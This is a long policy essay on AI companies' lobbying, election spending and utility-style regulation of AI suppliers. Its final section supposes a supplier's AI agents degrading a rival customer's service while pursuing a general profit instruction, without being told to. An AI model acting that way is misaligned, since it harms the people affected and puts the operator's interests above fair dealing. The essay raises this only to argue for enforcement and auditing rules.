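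That was cheap compared with what the companies stood to lose. Suppose the bill would have cost each of them $5 billion a year in profit. A $25 million campaign would pay for itself within a year if it cut the bill's chance of passing by half a percentage point. Now suppose the companies' combined loss of $20 billion would have gone to two million small sellers. Each would gain $10,000 a year, which isn't enough to hire a lobbyist, and each could hope that someone else would pay for the campaign. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson described how a few firms with a lot at stake organise more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake.

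The companies argued mainly that the bill would harm their users. Amazon warned that it could end fast Prime delivery, Google said it might have to stop showing maps in search results, and Apple said iPhones would become less secure. The bill included legal defences that covered some of these concerns, but it was unclear how courts would apply them. Twelve former national security officials, all with ties to the industry according to Politico, also warned that weakening American technology companies would help China.

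The bill might have failed even without the lobbying. Only about 2% of the bills introduced in a typical Congress become law, and this one faced a crowded calendar and a divided majority party. But few bills get through committee with this much support from both parties, and to stop it the companies only needed to raise enough doubt among senators to keep it off the schedule, not persuade a majority to vote no.

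### Attempts to override state AI laws

In the second fight, the industry needed Congress to act. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft supported the moratorium. They argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and burden small ones most. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed the moratorium as too blunt, and many state attorneys general and Republican governors also opposed it.

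On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because a compromise had collapsed the night before and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, voted to drop it. Republican leaders tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They considered adding the measure to the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out.

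President Trump then gave the industry part of what Congress had refused. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, however, and New York's governor signed a new AI law within days.

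By 2026 supporters of a federal override of state AI laws had to offer more regulation of developers in return. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would override state laws on the *development* of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. The 2025 moratorium had contained no such duties. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, objected that the draft would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three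 Years* (2026).

In July Obernolte introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would set uniform national standards for audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that separate Senate talks had stalled by late September. Some House Democrats wanted to delay the autumn recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of another revision, but the full text is still to come.

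Neither fight produced a federal law. Congress passes few laws, which protected the platforms from new regulation in 2022 and has since protected the states' AI laws from federal preemption. The companies' record suggests that they can often block legislation but have much less power to get the laws they want.

### Three state laws that passed

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms and required them to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had opposed it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill that Anthropic had endorsed. The law has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. Before the final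 vote, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours. As first passed, it also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million.

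Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois adopted this requirement, which California had dropped, despite the executive order and the industry's political spending.

Lobbying weakened the first two laws but did not prevent them. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, New York's maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2% of that revenue, while the EU can fine a gatekeeper up to 10%. But a company that conceals a serious incident also risks damaging its reputation and losing customers, so the reporting duties may matter more than the fines.

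All three laws deal with safety. None stops a model supplier from favouring its own applications, raising the prices a rival pays or buying a competitor, so a developer could obey all three and still control its market. The laws might slightly favour the largest developers. A $2 million audit, for example, would take 0.4% of the revenue of a developer just above the $500 million threshold, but 0.004% for one with $50 billion. But the threshold spares start-ups, which weakens the accusation by David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, that Anthropic supported regulation to hold back smaller competitors.

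### The money in the 2026 elections

Companies and individuals can give unlimited amounts to super PACs, committees that campaign for or against candidates but may not coordinate with them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors.

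The AI industry split over how strictly it should be regulated. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who together gave $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that none of the money went to elections.

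AI committees spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress, $50.2 million of it to help Democrats and $28.8 million to help Republicans, as White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, calculated from official filings. The main results come from Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, and, for Colorado, from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026):

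| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, including an allied committee's spending | None listed | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th district | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
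| Montana 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | None listed | Flint lost |
| Colorado 8th district | None listed | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

The New York primary accounted for more than a quarter of all the money spent. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future wanted to show other legislators that writing such a law could hurt them politically. Bores lost even though Public First spent almost twice as much supporting him as its opponents spent against him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not gain Leading the Future an ally.

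Sledge found that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews criticised her opponent, Graham, over the AI money, calling her "Data Center Darline". On the day of that election, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

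These results are a poor measure of the money's effect. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress. Many Republicans backed by AI money might therefore have lost anyway. A committee can also look successful by supporting candidates who are sure to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Money spent on a safe candidate won't change the election, but it may get the donor a meeting afterwards.

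Campaign spending may influence legislators more through fear of being targeted next than through the seats it wins. In 2024, Fairshake and other crypto committees spent $40 million on Ohio's Senate race, in which Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry, lost. The following year, Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted. Nobody can tell how many legislators changed their votes for fear of similar spending against them. In 2026, crypto committees spent $64 million to keep Brown out and he won, which gives other legislators less reason to be afraid. The AI committees have not stopped. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and both camps have moved into state elections, where the next AI laws may come from, according to Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*.

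### Influence without campaign money

Legislators depend on companies for technical knowledge. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and few of its members or staff have built an AI system. When they need to know whether a safety test is practical, the people best able to answer often work for the developers. The June draft reflects this dependence. It would have required each developer to choose and disclose its own thresholds for deciding whether a model posed a catastrophic risk. That may be sensible while the science is unsettled, but it lets the company set much of its own standard.

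Users' dependence on a service also helps companies lobby, as it did when Amazon warned about Prime. AI companies can't yet use that dependence as easily, because the state laws don't change what a chatbot's users see. It would be easier to use against a rule that removed a personal agent's access to someone's email. The government's dependence on AI is growing too, as the Pentagon's difficulty in removing Claude showed.

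Lobbyists used the argument about China against both platform and AI laws. It has some force against rules that delay the release of new models, if Chinese developers face no similar delay. It is much weaker against a ban on self-preferencing, since Google doesn't need to rank its own shopping service first to train a better model. Politicians may accept the argument in both cases because being wrong about China seems more dangerous than being wrong about search rankings.

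Public opinion has probably been the strongest limit on the AI companies. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed data centres in their area. The 2026 elections are evidence against the strongest form of the group's claim that the industry's money drowns out the public. The companies did better on issues that drew less public attention. Most voters had never heard of the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, and the December executive order needed only the agreement of the president, whose inauguration had received millions of dollars from AI companies.

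### A few powerful firms or a large industry

Large industries have political influence even when no company dominates them. American car dealers are mostly local businesses, yet they have persuaded many states to ban carmakers from selling directly to the public. Unlike Google, they have a presence in almost every legislator's district. So successful lobbying isn't enough to show that market concentration caused the success.

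A better test of whether a few firms hold power is who gains from the lobbying. The defeat of the platform bill helped a handful of companies and hurt others in the same industry, including Yelp and the search engine DuckDuckGo, which had supported the bill. If the industry had merely been large and popular, its companies would have been divided on the bill, and the smaller ones would have had a fair chance of winning. An override of state AI laws would have helped start-ups as well as Google, so the campaign for it is weaker evidence of the power of a few firms.

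In *Political Power and Market Power*, the economists Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti compared American companies' lobbying before and after mergers. They found that merged companies spent more on lobbying than the separate companies had. This supports Luigi Zingales's argument that market power and political power reinforce each other. But companies may merge when they expect political trouble, which could also explain the extra lobbying, and higher spending doesn't necessarily mean they got more of the policies they wanted.

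The split between the AI companies acts as a check only while there are several of them. Leading the Future would have faced much less opposition in New York if Anthropic's executives and allies had lacked their own money or shared its view of the risks. With one dominant developer, there might be no rich opponent to pay for the other side. But the two camps' disagreement is about safety rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models to companies whose products compete with theirs, so neither has an obvious reason to pay for a campaign for rules requiring model suppliers to treat those customers fairly.

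## Proposals to regulate AI suppliers like utilities

American law has long required some businesses that others depend on, such as railways and telephone companies, to serve all customers on equal terms. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professors Narechania and Sitaraman propose similar rules for companies that supply AI.

Politicians have taken up the idea. Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, called in 2026 for utility-style regulation and public ownership of AI companies, according to Bridge Michigan's *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI*. In December the Democratic congresswoman Pramila Jayapal proposed barring companies from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems. She confirmed that Amazon, headquartered in her district, would have to sell one of the two, according to Saxena (2026), *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass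 Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*.

*AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) explains that American lawmakers never had a fixed test for what counts as a utility. They looked for features that utilities tend to share: other businesses need the service as an input, customers can't trade it the way they trade goods, and something such as high switching costs keeps competition weak. An AI model that software makers rent has the first two features, and the main dispute is over whether anything keeps competition weak.

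### Four layers of supply

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the supply of AI into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. When they wrote, a question to ChatGPT passed through all four. The application sent it to the GPT-4 model, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia had designed and TSMC had made.

A company in one layer can favour its own business in the layer above, or copy its customers' products. Investors who expect such copying may refuse to finance a start-up. However, a copied company can still do well. In 2019 Amazon launched a cloud database service modelled on MongoDB, an open-source database, and MongoDB's annual revenue grew from about $270 million to about $2 billion over the next six years.

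The case for regulation is stronger in some layers than in others. Narechania and Sitaraman cite estimates that give Nvidia 80 to 95% of AI chips, and three companies dominate cloud computing. Use of AI models looked much less concentrated in Akimitsu's calculation, but the data came from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many suppliers' models. These customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so the figure is weak evidence about businesses that built their product around one model.

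Narechania and Sitaraman also doubted that open models would provide enough competition, because the models might quickly fall behind. That doubt looks too pessimistic, since Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter by July 2026, according to Akimitsu. Their other objection, which has held up better, is that anyone who runs an open model for many customers still needs chips and usually a cloud provider.

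### Why they want rules early

David Collingridge wrote in 1980 that regulators of a new technology at first know too little to write good rules, and that by the time they know enough, the industry is too powerful to accept them. Narechania and Sitaraman think regulators already know enough about AI, because the high cost of chips and data centres and other companies' dependence on them change slowly, even though models improve quickly.

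They also expect little help from the courts. In a 2009 case, internet providers complained that AT&T charged them a high wholesale price for its lines while selling its own internet service cheaply. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because competition law didn't oblige AT&T to sell them the lines in the first place. AI companies may also hesitate to sue one another, since one company's application may depend on another's model or cloud.

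But early rules can draw boundaries between industries in the wrong places. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* recounts that the United States regulated telephones, broadcasting and cable television separately before 1996, and that digital technology then let the same networks carry all three. The layers of AI, such as chips and cloud computing, could merge too. Nvidia has moved into cloud services, and the cloud companies design their own chips. Narechania and Sitaraman see this as a threat to competition, but they suggest not separating chips from cloud computing yet, because combining them might also bring benefits.

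### Tools borrowed from railways, telephones and banks

Structural separation bans a company from owning businesses in two layers. The Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped railways from carrying most goods in which they had an interest, so that a railway with a coal mine couldn't favour its own coal. In 1909 the Supreme Court let railways carry coal from mining companies whose shares they owned, and later rulings only partly closed that loophole. A rule separating AI companies would need a stricter definition of ownership, because many of them hold large stakes in one another.

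Jayapal's model is the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated commercial banks from investment banks. It kept the two businesses largely apart for decades, but banks campaigned against it, regulators gradually loosened it, and Congress repealed its main ownership restrictions in 1999.

Narechania and Sitaraman mainly propose separating cloud computing from the layers above it. That would split Google's cloud business from Gemini. It would affect Anthropic much less, because Anthropic rents its computing power and its conflict of interest is between its models and its applications.

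A line-of-business limit is a narrower form of separation that keeps a company out of one particular market. When a court settlement broke up AT&T in 1984, the new local telephone companies could not sell long-distance calls, because they controlled the lines that long-distance companies needed. The limit produced competition while it lasted. AT&T kept the long-distance business, but its share of that market fell from about 90% to roughly half by the mid-1990s. In 1996, Congress opened a way for the local companies to enter the long-distance market. Ten years later, the two largest local companies had bought the two largest long-distance companies.

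An equal-treatment duty lets a company operate in both layers but requires it to serve competitors on the same terms as its own business, often at published prices. Railways had such a duty from 1887, but they kept giving secret rebates to favoured customers, so Congress tightened the law in 1903. The telecommunications law of 1996 made local telephone companies lease parts of their networks to competitors at regulated prices. The companies fought the terms for eight years, until an appeals court threw out key rules in 2004. Narechania and Sitaraman consider equal treatment second best to separation because a regulator has to keep monitoring the company's behaviour.

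Public computing capacity would give researchers and small companies an alternative to the large cloud providers, and it might also restrain those providers' prices. Japan has been building a public supercomputer for AI companies. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource is meant to widen access for researchers, but Narechania and Sitaraman worry that the government will simply rent capacity from the dominant companies. The resource's pilot, which began in 2024, relied partly on contributions from Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

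Banking offers a precedent for a public alternative. American post offices ran savings accounts from 1911 to 1967. Deposits surged when banks failed in the Depression, then dwindled after deposit insurance made private banks safe and those banks paid better interest. Public computing could likewise be most useful during a shortage. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest a cooperative cloud owned by the universities and non-profit groups that use it, since these owners would have no reason to overcharge themselves.

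### A supplier that competes with its customer

Suppose a software company sells an invoicing service for $50 a month per customer. It pays $20 to the supplier of the AI model behind the service and spends $25 on everything else, so it earns $5. The supplier then launches its own invoicing service for $42. Running the model costs the supplier only $8, and its other costs are also $25, so it earns $9. The software company can't charge less than $45 without losing money, even though its other costs are no higher than the supplier's.

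After the 2009 ruling, the software company would probably lose an antitrust case over this. The proposed tools would treat it differently:

| Rule | What the supplier may not do | Who would detect a breach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating models from applications | Sell any application | Anyone who sees the product on sale | Customers lose the $42 service |
| Line-of-business limit | Sell invoicing software | Anyone who sees the product on sale | Disputes over what counts as invoicing software |
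| Equal treatment | Give its own service cheaper or better access to the model | A regulator with access to internal records | Constant monitoring |
| Price cap | Charge more than, say, $12 for the model | The software company | Estimating the supplier's costs |
| Portability | Stop customers from taking their data and settings elsewhere | The software company | Agreeing and updating common formats |
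| Public computing capacity | Nothing | No detection needed | Public money |

The bans are easy to enforce, but it is hard to define what they should cover. A general AI agent can write an invoice without a separate invoicing product, so a ban on invoicing software might change little. A ban on everything that customers use directly would force OpenAI to give up ChatGPT.

Equal treatment has a different weakness. If the supplier charged its own service $20 for the model, that service would lose $3 per customer on paper, but the company as a whole would still earn $9. The regulator would also have to require a retail price of at least $45, enough to cover the $20 fee and the other costs. Telephone regulators call this an imputation test. The test would save the software company, but customers would pay $3 more than the supplier wanted to charge.

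Quality is harder to check than price. The software company could notice if the model's answers became slower by sending it 10,000 test requests a day, which would cost $73,000 a year at 2 cents each. But it couldn't see whether the supplier's own service got faster answers. It might also be afraid to complain about a supplier it depends on.

A price cap of $12 would cut the software company's costs to $37, so it could match the $42 price. But without quality checks, the supplier might degrade the service, as in Besanson's model. Switching to another supplier that charged $12 would save as much without that risk, if switching were easy enough.

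### Making it easier to leave

Narechania and Sitaraman compare portability rules for AI to the rules that let people keep their telephone number when they change phone companies. Brian Viard, in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?* (2007), found that AT&T cut its margins on contracts with toll-free numbers as the start date for portability of those numbers approached. AT&T therefore lowered prices even for customers who stayed.

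For AI, a common interface would let a software company send the same request to any supplier's model. The models might answer differently, so the company would still have to retest its product, although AI agents could do much of that work. Gambacorta and Shreeti also see promise in fair access to cloud services and models, and in public datasets for training. The French competition authority has recommended portability for AI agents too.

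Software can also do the switching automatically. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes "routers" that send each task to the most suitable of many specialised models. The routers are guided by "judges", systems that score the models' answers. In one version, a cheap model tries first and a stronger model takes over if the judge rejects its answer. If the cheap model costs 1 cent per task and succeeds 70% of the time, and the strong one costs 10 cents, the average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 cents per task, plus the cost of judging.

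A software company that works this way can drop a supplier that mistreats it. Several of the paper's authors work at Martian, which sells routing. They concede that a few companies could come to dominate routing and would then decide which models get customers. Many specialised models are also adapted from a large developer's model, so software companies that use them still depend on large developers.

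### Chokepoints and financial ties

These rules would not help if a foreign government cut off a material that chipmakers need. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, and in 2024 it banned exports of the metal to the United States. Akimitsu points out that the danger is losing the supply, not paying more for it. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a tenfold price rise would make the chip less than 1% more expensive, but without gallium nobody could make the chip.

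Merger review can't create new supply, so Akimitsu argues for industrial policy. Refineries that already process bauxite and zinc could yield about five times current gallium production if they added equipment to recover the metal. Private companies hesitate to invest because Chinese producers can undercut them, and Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan gave up production when cheaper Chinese gallium came on the market. Industrial policy has limits, however. More secure chip supplies would not help the invoicing company, and subsidies can strengthen companies that are already dominant, as Narechania and Sitaraman warn about the $52.7 billion Congress committed to semiconductors in 2022.

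The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wants action across the whole AI supply chain at once. Its *Tackle Corporate Concentration Across the Entire AI Stack* criticises mergers and "circular" spending deals, in which, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI developer that spends the money on its chips. The institute wants more transparency about such investments and an end to federal subsidies for data centres. Disclosure would reveal financial ties that a ban on ownership might miss. But some of these deals help newcomers who might not otherwise be able to afford the chips.

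The opposite approach is to rely on new competitors and ordinary antitrust law. Its supporters can point to falling prices for AI models and changes in which company leads. Waiting for evidence of harm also avoids banning useful products because of a mistaken forecast. But antitrust cases are slow, and American judges have refused to order breakups even after finding illegal monopolies. Narechania and Sitaraman want to keep antitrust enforcement, but they don't expect it to be enough.

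### Incumbents and the cost of separation

Regulation can protect the companies it was meant to restrain. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, approved no new major carrier in 40 years, according to *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News. The board decided who could fly, on which routes and at what fares, but an equal-treatment duty that applies only to large suppliers would let newcomers enter without anyone's permission. The federal charters that Jayapal also proposes are closer to the airline system, and small developers would probably need an exemption from them.

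Separation can also raise prices. Suppose the model costs $20 per customer to run, the application costs nothing extra, and the number of customers in thousands is 100 minus the price. A company that owns both the model and the only application earns the most by charging $60, at which it has 40,000 customers. If separate companies own them, the model supplier charges $60 and the application maker adds $20. The price rises to $80 and the number of customers halves. Akimitsu traces this result to the economist Joseph Spengler, who published it in 1950.

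The second markup exists only because there is one application. If many application makers compete, each can add almost no markup, and the price falls back to $60. Cheaper software development therefore weakens the objection, because it brings in more application makers. Separation might still stop engineers from designing the model and the application together, and nobody has measured how large that loss would be.

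### Whether leading models are a natural monopoly

A market is a natural monopoly if one company can serve it more cheaply than several could. In the interview *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, Narechania explains that as AI systems get more expensive to develop, fewer companies can compete, which could leave one supplier or a handful.

How much duplication costs depends on whether training or inference is the larger expense:

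| | Training is the larger cost | Inference is the larger cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training one model | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| Inference for all customers | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Total with one supplier | $55 billion | $55 billion |
| Total with four suppliers | $205 billion | $70 billion |

In the second case, having four suppliers costs 27% more than having one. Customers would still pay less to four suppliers selling at cost than to a monopolist charging 40% above its own cost. AI agents use far more inference than chatbots, which moves the market towards the second case.

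If the first case is closer to the truth, splitting up model developers would waste money, but the argument for controlling the remaining supplier's prices would be strong. Several companies were selling leading models in late 2026, so the market was not yet a monopoly. But investors may be paying for some of the duplicated development, and they could stop.

### Safety oversight and competition

A government can inspect a few developers more easily than many. Competition may also push developers to release models before testing them properly. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) therefore wants leading developers to test one another's models, share incident reports and perhaps agree to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold.

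Antitrust law is an obstacle to a joint pause, which is an agreement between competitors to limit output. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution discourages cooperation, and proposes official guidance and legal protection for safety work. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

Their suspicion is reasonable, since companies that agreed to delay new models for six months could also save money and avoid price cuts. But it doesn't justify blocking all cooperation. A narrow exemption could cover test results and incident reports, exclude prices and release dates, and leave decisions about pauses to a public authority.

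Having few developers is also dangerous. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that if most hospitals relied on one model for a diagnosis, a single flaw could harm patients at all of them. Most of the tools they propose would also leave the number of leading developers unchanged. For example, a duty to treat invoicing companies equally would not create another developer to inspect. Public computing capacity might create new developers, but the government could require safety tests from anyone who used it to train a powerful model.

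### The regulator's own power

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls for a new expert agency because the US government has relied for decades on laws written for other industries. AI Now Institute's *Regulation* recommends independent testing throughout a model's development and more technical staff for enforcement agencies. But a spokesman for Mallory McMorrow, one of El-Sayed's opponents, called Michigan's utility regulation "slow, often unaccountable, and somehow always more expensive", according to The Manchester Mirror's *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI* (2026).

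An agency that could grant charters, set prices and order tests would have many ways to punish a company for its politics. Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, using powers much less suited to that purpose. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer agencies to courts partly because agencies respond more to elected governments, but that responsiveness also makes agencies easier to misuse.

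Congress could reduce the danger by giving officials less discretion. A ban on owning both a cloud service and a model developer leaves less room for favouritism than a power to decide whether each price is reasonable. Congress could also give price control and safety testing to separate agencies, though this would make coordination somewhat harder, and let companies challenge both agencies' decisions in court.

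### Rules for a supplier with almost no employees

If AI agents did nearly all the work at a model supplier and only 20 people remained, investigators would find few emails between employees and few witnesses to question, and whistleblower laws would protect very few people.

Separation and line-of-business limits would still work, since a regulator can check who owns a company and what it sells. A forced sale might become easier, because a court can order the seller to hand over code, trained models and the instructions for its agents, but can't order engineers to join the buyer. Portability rules would work too, because customers notice when they can't leave, and public computing capacity doesn't depend on the supplier's staff.

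Rules requiring equal treatment would be the hardest to enforce. If a competitor's service became slower, no engineer could testify about why. The supplier's AI agents might have caused the slowdown while following a general instruction to raise profits, without anyone telling them to harm a competitor. The rules should therefore forbid unequal quality whatever its cause, so that a regulator doesn't have to prove intent.

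The regulator would also need records to replace the missing witnesses. It could require the supplier to keep its agents' instructions, code changes and service measurements for five years, and to send copies to an outside auditor as they are made so that nobody could later alter them unnoticed. These records could be more complete than an employee's memory. The law could make a named executive personally liable for false or missing records.
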